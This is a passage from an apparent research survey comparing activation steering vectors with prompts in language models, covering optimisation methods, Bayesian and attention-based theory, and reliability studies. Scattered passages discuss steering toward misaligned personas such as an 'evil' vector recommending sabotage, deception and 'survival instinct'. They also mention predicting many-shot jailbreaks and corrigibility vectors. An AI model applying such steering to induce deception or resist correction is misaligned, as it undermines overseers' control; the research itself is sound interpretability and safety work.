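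The researchers also trained versions without using the prompted activations, only to make the prompted responses more likely. In Gemma-2-2B, this raised the success rate from 39.0% to 54.9% when steering one layer, and from 61.2% to 68.7% when steering all layers, slightly above the 66.8% for prompting. Excluding the five types that need a number or phrase, the all-layer version beat prompting in three of the four models. For most of the models, the format vectors trained without the prompted activations worked best.

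### Similar activations from different vectors

Several methods imitated the same prompt well but found different directions. The constant and token-specific all-layer methods both produced activations close to the prompted ones, yet their vectors at the same layer had low cosine similarity. The single-layer vectors were almost at right angles to the all-layer ones.

Heyman and Vandeputte attribute this to training, which adjusts the vectors at all layers together. A vector at layer 12 may prepare for or correct the change made at layer 20, and many combinations of vectors can produce nearly the same activations, so a learned vector at one layer does not necessarily show what the prompt does there. To find that out, they recommend replacing the prompt's contribution at one layer at a time while the prompt acts normally at all the others.

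Venkatesh and Kurapath found a similar mismatch with simpler vectors. They extracted each trait's vector in two ways, as a difference in means and as a first principal component. The two versions had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, but the resulting trait scores never differed by much more than a quarter of a standard deviation. However, the pair at −0.54 pointed in largely opposite directions. Reversing a strong steering vector should reverse its effect, so probably neither vector in that pair had much effect. Heyman and Vandeputte's evidence is better because they compared the steered activations with the prompted ones as well as judging the text.

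### Vectors much larger than the prompt's shift

A steering vector can also differ from a prompt in size. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared function vectors with the prompts they came from. They gave a Qwen model examples of turning verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model examples of translation into Spanish. They shuffled the answers in both sets of examples, as Todd and colleagues had, then tried to restore the right answer by changing the last token's activation.

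For the first row of the table, they replaced that activation with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer. This produced the right answer for all 64 test prompts. The other rows show how much of the resulting gain in log-odds each smaller intervention achieved.

| Intervention at the last token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, chosen layer and all later ones | 100% | 100% |
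| Correct prompt's activation, chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at full size | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector shortened to the size of the prompt's shift | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The full-size function vectors were 77 times as long as the typical shift between the shuffled and correct prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the length of that shift, they had almost no effect, and the prompt's actual activation had almost none either. At that layer and token, the vector was clearly not recreating the state that a good prompt produces.

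The vector's direction mattered more in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, other vectors of the same length had little effect or a negative one, even when they pointed along the prompt's shift. In Qwen, the function vector for a different task worked at least as well as the past-tense vector, so success in Qwen is weak evidence that the vector represents the past tense.

These results do not contradict the close match that Heyman and Vandeputte found by imitating the prompt at many tokens and layers, because Shih and colleagues changed only one activation. A prompt can deliver its information gradually. After a single replacement, the later layers still attend to the shuffled examples and miss what the correct examples would have added there. An oversized vector may work because it makes up for all the missing contributions at once. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and layer per model,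 chosen because steering worked well there.

### Searching for text that matches a vector

Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, reversed the comparison. This bachelor's thesis from ETH Zürich starts with a vector that makes a model answer in German, and searches for text that has the same effect on the activations:

1. Build the vector as the difference in means between German and English versions of the same questions and answers, at four layers.
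2. Take an English request and add twice the vector to the activations of the template tokens, the fixed markers between the user's message and the model's reply. Record the resulting activations as the target.
3. Append 20 tokens to the request, at first just "x" repeated, and measure how far the template tokens' activations are from the target.
4. Use gradients to shortlist promising replacements, try 512 versions with one token changed in each, and keep the best. Repeat this 250 times.

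The distance, or loss, is

L(text) = sum over the four layers and all template tokens of ‖a − t‖²

where a is an activation with the added text and t is the target at the same layer and token. Akar used the template tokens because they are the same for every request and come just before the reply.

On 30 English requests, the text found for each one usually worked:

| Model | Answers in German, search started from "x x … x" | Answers in German, search started from "Please answer in German" |
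|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.7% | 93.3% |

Gemma-2-2B answered 27 of the 30 requests in German with the vector itself added at the template tokens, and 26 with the optimised text. Text optimised instead to make the model begin with a fixed German phrase succeeded only 36.7% of the time, although a different phrase might have done better. The match was weaker for a second behaviour Akar tried.

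Starting the search from a readable instruction made almost no difference, as the second column shows. Akar attributes this to the search method, which changes tokens one at a time and does not keep the text coherent. The result therefore doesn't show how closely an ordinary request for German resembles the vector. To test this directly, one could compute the loss for "Please answer in German" before any optimisation and compare it with the loss of the final text.

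How well the text works depends on more than the vector. Akar also searched for a single text that would work for many requests, using 20 requests for the search and 30 others for testing. In Gemma-2-2B, this text succeeded on 90% of the search requests and 73.3% of the test requests. It also produced German 65% of the time in an older model of the same size, but only 5% of the time in the larger Gemma-2-9B. Akar then had GPT-5.5 make the text readable to a person halfway through the search, and continued the search from that version. Success on the test requests rose to 96.7%, and the resulting text worked every time in Gemma-2-9B.

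The final loss was about the same with and without the rewriting, so a closer match to the vector does not explain the improvement. GPT-5.5 may have turned a string that happened to produce the right activations into something closer to a request for German, which other models could also understand. If so, the most effective text worked partly as an ordinary prompt.

Akar also turned the optimised texts back into vectors by subtracting the activations without the text from those with it. Adding the average of these vectors to the template tokens in Gemma-2-2B produced German 66.7% of the time, and 80% at double strength. Using only the vector from the text for the same request did worse, at 50% and 63.3%. As with contrast pairs, averaging probably removes what is specific to each text. The text itself worked better than either kind of vector, perhaps because the model can attend to it throughout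 the reply.

These results are consistent with the theorem that no prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation. The loss in Akar's search fell quickly for about 100 steps and then levelled off above zero. When Akar let the search choose continuous vectors instead of real tokens, the loss fell lower than it did with any text, but converting each vector to the nearest real token produced no German.

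Mishra and colleagues found no prompt that exactly matched the activations produced by steering three small models with an "evil" persona vector. They used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered ordinary prompts perfectly but failed at the first token when the model was steered. When they took the closest token at each position instead, the result in most cases was the original prompt. For example, when asked for advice on getting ahead quickly in a career, the steered model recommended sabotage. The closest prompt was the same question, which the unsteered model answered with ordinary advice about setting clear goals. The steered activations were closer to those of this harmless prompt than to any alternative the algorithm tried, even though the model behaved completely differently. The overall distance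 between activations can therefore be a poor guide to behaviour.

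## Mathematical accounts of why prompts and steering vectors act alike

A prompt and a steering vector can produce the same behaviour from different activations, so an explanation of why they act alike has to identify what they have in common. Two teams have proposed mathematical explanations. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe how the probability of a behaviour changes, leaving out most of the detail inside the model. Zhu and Zhu instead analyse a single attention head, the component through which a prompt influences later tokens.

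### Examples as evidence, steering as a change of prior

Bigelow and colleagues first posted their theory in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They treat a language model as if it were estimating whether a text calls for some concept, such as the persona of a moral nihilist, who thinks that nothing is right or wrong. They call the estimated probability the model's belief. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability:

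log posterior odds = log prior odds + log evidence ratio

The prior odds are the odds of the persona without any context, and the posterior odds are its odds given the context. The evidence ratio is the probability of the context if the persona applies, divided by its probability if the persona doesn't.

Suppose the context consists of N examples, each a question with the answer that the persona would give. If every example counted equally, the log evidence would grow in proportion to N. Real language models learn more slowly than that, and earlier studies had found that the benefit of each further example falls roughly as a power of the number already seen. If example n adds A/n^α, where α is between 0 and 1, the total is approximately

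A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ γN^(1−α), with γ = A/(1−α)

For steering, Bigelow and colleagues assume the linear representation hypothesis. The log-odds of the persona are then a dot product w·h plus a constant, as in the two-number example, where h is the activation and w is the readout vector. Adding c·v to h raises the log-odds by c(w·v), whatever the input was. A change that is the same for every input has the same effect as a change in the prior odds. With a for w·v and b for the original log prior odds, the complete belief model is

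log-odds = b + a·c + γN^(1−α)

The addition in this formula follows from Bayes' rule, but the power law is taken from measured learning curves. Bayes' rule alone would not produce it, because an ideal reasoner who treated the examples as independent would give them all the same weight.

### Why a steady change looks sudden

To illustrate the formula with made-up values, suppose b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, and a steering vector adds 3 to the log-odds. Without steering, the log-odds are −6 + 1.5√N.

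| Examples | Log-odds, no vector | Probability, no vector | Log-odds, vector added | Probability, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | 0.002 | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | −4.5 | 0.01 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| 4 | −3.0 | 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| 9 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| 25 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 4.5 | 0.99 |
| 36 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 6.0 | 0.998 |

The log-odds rise by 1.5 from each row to the next, but the probability hardly moves at first, climbs from 0.18 to 0.82 between 9 and 25 examples, and then levels off. The same vector adds 5 percentage points to the probability with no examples and 45 with 16, so someone who tested it only without examples could conclude that it barely works.

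The persona becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = (−(b + a·c)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Here N* is 16 without the vector and (3/1.5)² = 4 with it. Subtracting the vector would raise N* to 36. A few more examples or a slightly larger coefficient can change a model's usual answer near the crossover. Bigelow and colleagues suggest this could help predict many-shot jailbreaks, which fill a long prompt with examples of the behaviour the attacker wants.

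The formula also implies that the number of examples a vector is equivalent to depends on how many the prompt already contains. Adding this vector to a prompt with no examples has the same effect as adding 4. Adding it to a prompt with 16 examples has the same effect as adding 20 more, because later examples contribute less.

### How well the formula fits

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five personas that the model normally avoids: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona has 1,000 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" The persona's answer is "Yes" to half and "No" to the rest, so a vector that only favoured "Yes" would not do better overall. The researchers built a CAA vector for each persona, added it at layer 12, and measured the probability of the persona's answer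 after 0 to 128 examples.

For each number of examples, they averaged this probability over 100 randomly drawn sequences. The 29 steering coefficients and 25 context lengths gave 725 averages for each persona, and they fitted the four parameters a, b, γ and α to these averages. They then repeated the fit with some steering coefficients left out, usually three neighbouring ones at a time, and predicted the results for those coefficients.

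| Test | Correlation with held-out results | Correlation for the crossover point |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | not given |
| Traits the model readily shows, such as an interest in science | 0.87 | not given |
| Sentiment with flipped labels | 0.96 | not given |

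In the flipped-label test, which doesn't involve personas, the model has to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples swap the labels' meanings according to a fixed rule. The steering vector is the difference between activations with swapped and ordinary labels. The model needed many more examples to learn this rule than to adopt a persona, yet the same formula described its progress. This makes it less likely that the result depends on something peculiar to yes/no questions about character.

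A correlation of 0.98 is easier to reach here than it sounds, because after enough examples the model gives the persona's answer almost every time. A large share of the 725 averages therefore lie on a plateau near 1, and many different S-shaped curves would fit them. Most of the coefficients are also only 0.1 apart, so predicting the results for three missing ones mainly means interpolating between nearby known results. Predicting the crossover point is harder because behaviour changes fastest there, and the correlations are still between 0.91 and 0.97. A stricter test would fit a rival formula in which the vector's effect depends on the number of examples, and check whether it predicts the missing results any better.

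The formula fails when the coefficient is large. It predicts that a big enough positive coefficient will make the persona's answer nearly certain, but when Bigelow and colleagues tried coefficients of up to 10, the probability eventually moved towards 0.5, which is chance on these questions. Even a very long series of examples did not prevent this. The predicted S-shape held between coefficients of −1.5 and 1.5 for moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning, and between −3 and 3 for the other three personas. The researchers attribute the failure to large vectors pushing activations outside the range where the linear representation hypothesis applies. In one model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect at any strength.

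Another of their results does not fit well with the assumption that one direction represents the belief in every context. They rebuilt the psychopathy vector from prompts that already contained examples. After a single example, the new vector was abruptly less similar to the original, and it steered the model less when both vectors had the same length. They have no explanation for this yet.

### Addition does not require a shared direction

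Suppose the readout vector in the two-number example were (1, 1), so that the log-odds were the sum of the activation's two numbers. Examples in the prompt might raise only the first number, and the steering vector only the second. They would then move the activation in perpendicular directions, but their effects on the log-odds would still add exactly as the belief model predicts, with the same S-shaped curves and crossover points.

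The good fit is therefore evidence that prompts and vectors contribute to the same decision, but not that they do so through the same direction. We also can't tell from the output whether steering changes a prior, because the terms are added and the vector could equally be called a fixed piece of extra evidence. The name "prior" fits because the change doesn't depend on the context, but using it doesn't identify a place in the network where priors are stored.

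### A rough check with system prompts

If the belief model also applies to written instructions, a system prompt should contribute a fixed amount of evidence, and a steering vector should add the same log-odds whichever system prompt is used. Before the belief model existed, Rimsky and colleagues published average probabilities for CAA vectors combined with system prompts in Llama 2 13B Chat. The gains in the table are newly calculated from those averages. Each gain is the log-odds with the vector minus the log-odds without it.

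| Behaviour | No system prompt | Positive prompt | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 1.30 | 1.26 | 0.24 |
| "Survival instinct" | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.21 |
| Siding with other AIs | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Hallucination | 1.11 | 1.82 | 0.87 |
| Immediate reward | 0.70 | 1.30 | 0.36 |
| Refusal | 0.55 | −0.50 | 0.54 |
| Sycophancy | −0.13 | −0.18 | −0.12 |

The gains for "survival instinct" are almost the same under all three conditions, as they should be if the effects of the prompt and the vector simply add, and those for siding with other AIs are close to one another. For corrigibility, the vector adds 1.30 without a prompt and 1.26 with a positive one, but only 0.24 with a negative one. The vectors for hallucination and immediate reward also add least under the negative prompt. This might mean that an explicit prohibition weakens the vector's effect, which would contradict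 the belief model.

However, averaging over questions could produce the same pattern even if the vector added exactly 1.30 to the log-odds of every question. If two questions each have log-odds of 0, their average probability is 0.50, and adding 1.30 to both raises it to 0.79, a gain of 1.30 in log-odds. If their log-odds are instead −4 and 4, the average probability is still 0.50, but adding 1.30 to both raises it only to 0.53, an apparent gain of 0.12 in log-odds, because both answers were already nearly certain. If the negative prompt made the model firmly reject correction on some questions and firmly accept it on others, the average could stay near 0.5 while the vector's apparent effect fell sharply.

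The table is therefore too rough a check to confirm or refute addition. One could settle the matter by comparing the gain in log-odds on each of the 50 questions. Bigelow and colleagues also average probabilities before fitting, so their results have a milder version of the same problem. They report that their formula fits these averages better than it fits the raw data.

### How changing one token can replace another

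The belief model doesn't explain how a vector could come to do a prompt token's work. Zhu and Zhu (October 2026) show how this can happen in one attention head. The head multiplies each available token's activation by two matrices to get a key k, which affects how much attention the token receives, and a value v, which is the information the head takes from it. The token whose output the head is computing supplies a query q. The weight on token j and the head's output are

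a_j = exp(q·k_j/√d)

output = (sum of all a_j·v_j) / (sum of all a_j)

where d is the number of entries in a key. An extra prompt token adds one more term to each sum. To get the same output without it, an experimenter can change the key and value of a token that is already there, so that it contributes as much as the two tokens would have contributed together.

In this example, each value is a single number, and the other tokens have a combined weight of 6 and an average value of 1.

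| Case | Last input token | Extra prompt token | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | weight 1, value 2 | none | 8/7 = 1.14 |
| Prompt token added | weight 1, value 2 | weight 3, value 10 | 38/10 = 3.8 |
| Last input token steered | weight 4, value 8 | none | 38/10 = 3.8 |

The steered token has the combined weight of the two tokens, 1 + 3 = 4, and their weighted average value, (1×2 + 3×10)/4 = 8. Both sums are then the same as with the extra prompt token, so the output is also the same.

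Steering adds a single vector r to the token's activation, which changes the key and the value together. Zhu and Zhu therefore construct r in two parts. The first moves the activation towards that of the prompt token, in this case three quarters of the way, which gives the right value. The second is a multiple of a vector z that changes the attention score without changing the value, which gives the right weight.

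The theorem requires a vector z that the value matrix maps to zero but whose key has a nonzero dot product with the query. The first condition is usually easy to meet, because an attention head typically compresses an activation with thousands of entries into a value with about a hundred, which discards most directions. The second condition must hold for at least one of those discarded directions.

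### When the match breaks down

The proof uses the same query in both cases and holds the original activations of all tokens fixed. It also omits the model's encoding of word order and the rescaling of activations before attention. In a real model, a change at one layer alters the queries, keys and values at later layers, so an exact match in one head does not guarantee a match in the rest of the network.

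Even within the head, the vector is fitted to one query, and each new token in the reply has its own. Suppose the next query doubles the extra prompt token's weight from 3 to 6 and leaves every other weight alone. The prompted output becomes 68/13, or about 5.2, while the steered output is still 3.8. The match stays exact if the new query preserves both the ratio of the prompt token's weight to the last input token's weight and the factor by which steering multiplies the last input token's weight. These requirements restrict the query along at most two directions, so in a head with 128 numbers per query, the query could still change freely along at least 126 others.

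For queries that don't meet these requirements, Zhu and Zhu prove a limit on the error:

error ≤ D(2‖k_p − k_t‖ + ‖s‖)·ρ / (4√d)

D is the largest distance between any two of the original values, k_p and k_t are the original keys of the prompt token and the last input token, and s is the change that steering makes to k_t. ρ is the distance from the new query to the nearest query that is certain to preserve the match. Doubling ρ doubles the limit on the error, but the error can never exceed D.

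Longer prompts are harder to match because each extra token adds a key, and so another ratio of weights that the query has to preserve. With m prompt tokens and k steered tokens, there can be up to m + k restricted directions. A 50-token prompt and one steered token could restrict 51 of the 128 directions. Steering more tokens doesn't help, since they all receive the same vector and their keys add more restrictions.

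Zhu and Zhu checked these predictions on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, an open model, using its actual attention computation, including word order and rescaling. The number of unrestricted directions fell as they added prompt tokens or steered tokens. The error was very small for matching queries, grew as the query moved away from them, and was generally larger with more tokens.

A layer also has many heads, and one vector has to work for all of them. Zhu and Zhu give an example of two heads that can each be matched by a separate vector but not by the same one. The heads' errors may still cancel when the layer combines their outputs, so a single vector can sometimes match the layer as a whole even when none can match every head.

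Researchers normally obtain steering vectors by methods other than this construction, such as taking a difference in means. For a safety prompt in OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu compared the difference-in-means vector with the vector that best matched the prompt's attention output across all heads. The cosine similarity was positive at every layer they evaluated, which they describe as partial alignment. The theorem thus shows that a suitable vector can exist, but it does not fully explain why the commonly used vectors work.

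### Steering only the first few tokens

If steering can work through attention as a prompt does, it may not have to continue throughout the reply. Zhu and Zhu's Prefix Steering adds an ordinary difference-in-means vector at the last prompt token, sometimes continues for a few generated tokens, and then stops. In one demonstration with a request for drug synthesis instructions, steering a single token led the model to begin its answer with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering.

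The researchers compared steering one or five tokens with steering the whole reply, in four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. For safety, positive sentiment and politeness, they made each vector from 100 positive and 100 negative sentences and limited replies to 512 tokens. Two further tasks required the final answer to a maths problem in a particular format, either in a box or in plain text, after up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. They used 50 examples to choose the layer and strength, and considered only settings that kept at least 80% of the unsteered model's score on a general ability test.

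Steering for only one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and reduced the model's accuracy less. Prompts did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering had the stronger effect on safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suspect that the models tend to put mathematical answers in boxes, and that a plain-text instruction has to overcome this tendency.

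Steering fewer tokens may require a stronger intervention. To match the effect of adding λ·r at several tokens by steering only one of them, the paper's approximation multiplies λ by the total attention weight on all those tokens and divides by the weight on the chosen one. If 128 tokens with equal weights each receive a coefficient of 0.1, a single token would need 12.8. On OLMo, the strength given by this formula produced the smallest average difference in attention output of those tested. The best strength for behaviour may be different, because matching continuous steering more closely could also reproduce the damage it does.

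Bao, Li and colleagues tested a related method in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (May 2026). They trained vectors for use at four prompt tokens and compared them with vectors trained for use at every token. The steering score, from 0 to 2, combines how well the text expresses a requested concept, how well it follows the user's instruction, and how fluent it is. The three unsteered models, from smallest to largest, got 79%, 93% and 97% of a set of grade-school maths problems right.

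| Measure | Model | Prompt | Vector at every token | Vector at four prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering score, ordinary requests | Gemma-2-2B | 0.698 | 0.769 | 0.803 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 1.075 | 0.886 | 0.905 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 1.060 | 0.982 | 1.102 |
| Steering score, long maths prompts | Gemma-2-2B | 1.03 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 1.47 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
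| Maths accuracy | Gemma-2-2B | 61.0% | 5.6% | 50.3% |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 88.6% | 4.2% | 66.8% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 93.4% | 6.9% | 79.2% |

On ordinary requests, steering four tokens worked slightly better than steering all of them, and it preserved far more of the models' mathematical ability. But in the samples Bao and colleagues used to choose the four positions, the average request was 13 to 21 tokens long, so four tokens were a fifth or more of it. The maths prompts were around 1,000 tokens long, and on those the four-token vectors did worse than continuous steering in both Gemma models. One would expect this if steered tokens have to compete with all the others for attention, although the four-token vectors evidently did not have this problem in Qwen.

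Bao and colleagues also warn that a vector made to be added at every token cannot be reused unchanged on a few prompt tokens, because the best direction differs and the strength has to be chosen again. Zhu and Zhu chose the strength again but kept the ordinary direction. Their results suggest that this direction often works well enough, even if a specially trained one would be better.

The lasting effect of steering one token has two possible explanations. Later tokens may keep attending to the altered activation, as they would to an instruction. Or the vector may change only the first few words, and the model then continues as it would from any text with that opening. For example, a reply that begins with "Sorry" is likely to remain a refusal whether or not the altered activation is still available. The answer-format results are harder to explain by the opening words alone, but the reasoning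 between the opening and the answer could still carry hints about the format. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments don't separate these explanations. One test would be to restore the token's original activation after the first few words and check whether the behaviour continues.

### From a single head to a whole prompt

The attention result and the belief model describe different parts of the process, and nobody has derived one from the other. A derivation would have to show that the outputs of many heads, after passing through the remaining layers, become regular additions to the log-odds. The finding that each example contributes its own estimate to a function vector partly connects the two, and the division in the attention formula may also help. Because a head computes a weighted average rather than a total, doubling the number of examples less than doubles their share of the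 attention, which might help explain why evidence grows more slowly than N. But that share cannot exceed 1, while the power law has no upper limit.

*Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) offers a third account, which also covers edits to a model's weights. It treats a prompt's effect as a separate update for each token, then combines these updates into "thought patches" that are the same for every token and can be added permanently to the weights. A patch can reproduce what the updates have in common, but it loses the variation that occurs when a real prompt changes some tokens far more than others.

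These accounts do not prove that a whole prompt is equivalent to one vector. Zhu and Zhu match the output of one attention head under fixed conditions. They suggest that one could in principle look for a different vector at each layer, but they do not prove equivalence across the full model. Bigelow and colleagues predict only the probability of an answer, and many different internal states could produce the same probability.

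Researchers could test whether examples work through the steering direction by fixing the activation's projection onto that direction at the value it has when the prompt contains no examples. If the examples act only through this direction, the log-odds should return to b, however many examples the prompt contains. If they act by another route, most of the γN^(1−α) term should remain.

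## How reliably steering vectors work and how they compare with prompts

Under the belief model, a steering vector adds the same amount to the log-odds of a behaviour whatever the input. Bigelow and colleagues tested this using averages over 100 sequences, which can hide large differences between inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each input separately and found that the same vector often makes a behaviour more likely on some inputs and less likely on others.

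### Steerability as a slope

Tan and colleagues built CAA vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of which test for a single opinion or character trait. For each question, they computed the log-odds of the answer that shows the behaviour over the other answer. They did this at seven steering coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is the steerability.

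Suppose that over this range the log-odds rise steadily from −3 to 3 on one question, a slope of 2, and fall from 1.5 to −1.5 on another, a slope of −1. The average slope of 0.5 makes the vector look mildly effective, although it works well on the first question and has the opposite of the intended effect on the second.

Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and every dataset had some inputs with negative slopes, meaning that steering moved the model's behaviour the wrong way. In several datasets this happened for almost half the inputs. In some of these, such as the one about preferring immediate rewards, the slopes formed two separate clusters, which suggests that some hidden factor divides the questions into two groups.

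One such factor is the answer format. Tan and colleagues made A and B the matching answer equally often, and did the same with "Yes" and "No". Even so, one corrigibility vector worked better when the corrigible answer was B, while a self-awareness vector worked better when the matching answer was A. Vectors also tended to work better when the matching answer was "Yes".

Making A and B the matching answer equally often removes the average difference between the letters from the vector, but later layers may still respond to the vector differently depending on which letter matches. For example, if the slope is 2.5 when the matching answer is B and −0.5 when it is A, the average is 1, but the vector shifts the model away from the matching answer on half the inputs. A small leftover bias toward B in the vector would produce the same pattern. The answer format explained much of the variation in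 steerability in some datasets, but most of the variation in others remained unexplained.

### Agreement between models and prompts

Tan and colleagues ran the same tests on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat and ranked the datasets by steerability in each model. The rank correlation was 0.769, where 1 would mean the same order. Steering at another layer did not make the least steerable datasets steerable. They conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset and less on the model. But each dataset combines a behaviour with a particular set of questions, so the correlation doesn't show whether some behaviours are inherently hard to steer or some sets of questions test them poorly.

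They also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged each behaviour, then steered with vectors made without those instructions. The datasets kept roughly the same ranking for how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen, but steering was somewhat less effective on average. It tended to transfer worse when the instruction had changed the model's behaviour more, although this link was weak. This is a problem for developers, who mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't already do.

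The instructions also changed the vectors. The more two versions of a prompt differed in the behaviour they produced, the less similar their vectors were, with rank correlations of −0.63 in Llama and −0.86 in Qwen. Bigelow and colleagues similarly found that a single example in the prompt abruptly changed their psychopathy vector. Both results suggest that one direction does not represent a behaviour equally well in every context.

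### Predicting which vectors will work

In a master's thesis, Braun looked for the causes of these failures using 36 datasets of the same kind. Braun built each vector from 250 questions, added it to Llama 2 7B Chat at a coefficient of 1, and tested it on 500 other questions. The vectors moved the model the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

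Two properties of the training activations predicted the failures. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation differences from the individual questions. In this example, each behaviour has three questions and each difference has two numbers:

| Question | Behaviour 1: difference | Similarity to vector | Behaviour 2: difference | Similarity to vector |
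|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | 0.95 | (3, 1) | 0.95 |
| Second | (3, −1) | 0.95 | (3, −1) | 0.95 |
| Third | (3, 0) | 1.00 | (−3, 0) | −1.00 |
| Average | (3, 0) | 0.97 | (1, 0) | 0.30 |

The steering vector is the average difference. For behaviour 2, the third question's difference points the opposite way, so adding the vector will probably push the model away from the behaviour on that question. The reversal also makes the vector a third as long as it would otherwise be.

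The second property is separability, which compares the projections of activations with and without the behaviour onto the steering direction:

d′ = (average with the behaviour − average without it) / (typical spread within each group)

If the averages are 1 and −1 and the spread is 0.25, d′ is 8 and the groups hardly overlap. If the spread is 2, d′ is 1, and for bell-shaped groups a random activation with the behaviour would have a higher projection than a random one without it 76% of the time.

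Across the 36 datasets, higher values of either measure were associated with larger average effects and fewer inputs that steering shifted in the wrong direction. A developer could compute both measures before steering the model, because they require only the activations used to build the vector.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Steering might also be unreliable because a dataset mixes several behaviours, each with a good direction of its own. For example, the third question for behaviour 2 might test something different from the other two. One could check this by grouping questions with similar differences and building a separate vector for each group.

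More data would probably not solve the problem, because most of the vectors had nearly stopped changing direction after 150 questions. Changing the training prompts didn't solve it either. Braun tried seven kinds, some with instructions or five worked examples, and none was clearly best. Depending on the kind, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29–43% of inputs. The resulting vectors differed in direction but had similar average effects, so the success of one vector doesn't show that it is the model's own direction for the behaviour.

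The thesis also reports that classifiers found directions that completely separated the two groups of activations, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that the model represents those behaviours along some other direction, because the classifiers used only 1,000 activations with 4,096 numbers each. With fewer points than dimensions, a classifier can almost always separate any two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random.

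### Fifty behaviours in free text

Multiple-choice questions measure only the choice between two tokens. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, instead had Llama 3.1 8B write free text for 50 behaviours in five categories. They built each vector from five prompts that encouraged the behaviour and five that discouraged it, combined with 20 questions, and added it at layer 15. They compared the vectors with one-line prompts of the form "You are" followed by a description. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each response showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

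| Category | Steering vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for the fifth category, style and format, varied widely. Steering could produce double spacing, for example, but did worse than the prompt at producing capital letters.

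Steering's main failure was poor text quality. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting, and coherence averaged 49.3 compared with about 88. These averages cover all the trials, so they may include coefficients that nobody would use in practice. As the coefficient increased, the behaviour strengthened to a peak and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

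This damage makes some of the successes hard to interpret. Steering raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points compared with prompting, and Bas and Novak take this as a sign that hallucination is easy to amplify. But a model that can no longer follow the question will also make things up, so the score may partly measure the damage.

They explain the weak results for public figures by arguing that steering can change a model's disposition but cannot supply knowledge. Function vectors contradict a strict version of this claim, since adding one vector can make a model recall the capital of whatever country the prompt names. A more likely problem is that a single average over answers to 20 general questions contains little of Marie Curie's biography. When her name is in the prompt, the model can attend to it throughout the response and recall facts about her as they become relevant.

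Bas and Novak also found that the gap between positive and negative examples did not predict success (a correlation of −0.045). This is compatible with Braun's result, because d′ divides the gap by the spread. A gap of 10 with a spread of 10 gives a d′ of 1, while a gap of 2 with a spread of 0.25 gives 8. Braun also measured success by the change that steering caused, whereas Bas and Novak used the final score, which can be high for a trait the model already shows.

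### Writing styles, new tasks and combinations

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, 2026) used the persona-vector method to make 36 vectors for writing preferences and tested them on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They avoided much of the damage from steering by choosing a layer and coefficient for each vector that kept average coherence at 75 out of 100 or more wherever possible.

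Bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, and formal and informal tone were among the ten most successful styles in both models. Rhyme, screenplays, conditional sentences and the third person were among the ten least successful in both. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering suits styles that affect the whole text. Rhyme, for instance, matters mainly at the ends of lines, but a constant vector pushes every token equally.

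Capitalising some words for emphasis is also a local style, yet it was among the most successful, possibly because an extra capitalised word does no harm, whereas a rhyme has to match a word from an earlier line. If so, a constant vector handles coordination between tokens badly. Heyman and Vandeputte's vectors had similar trouble with JSON, where every bracket must be matched.

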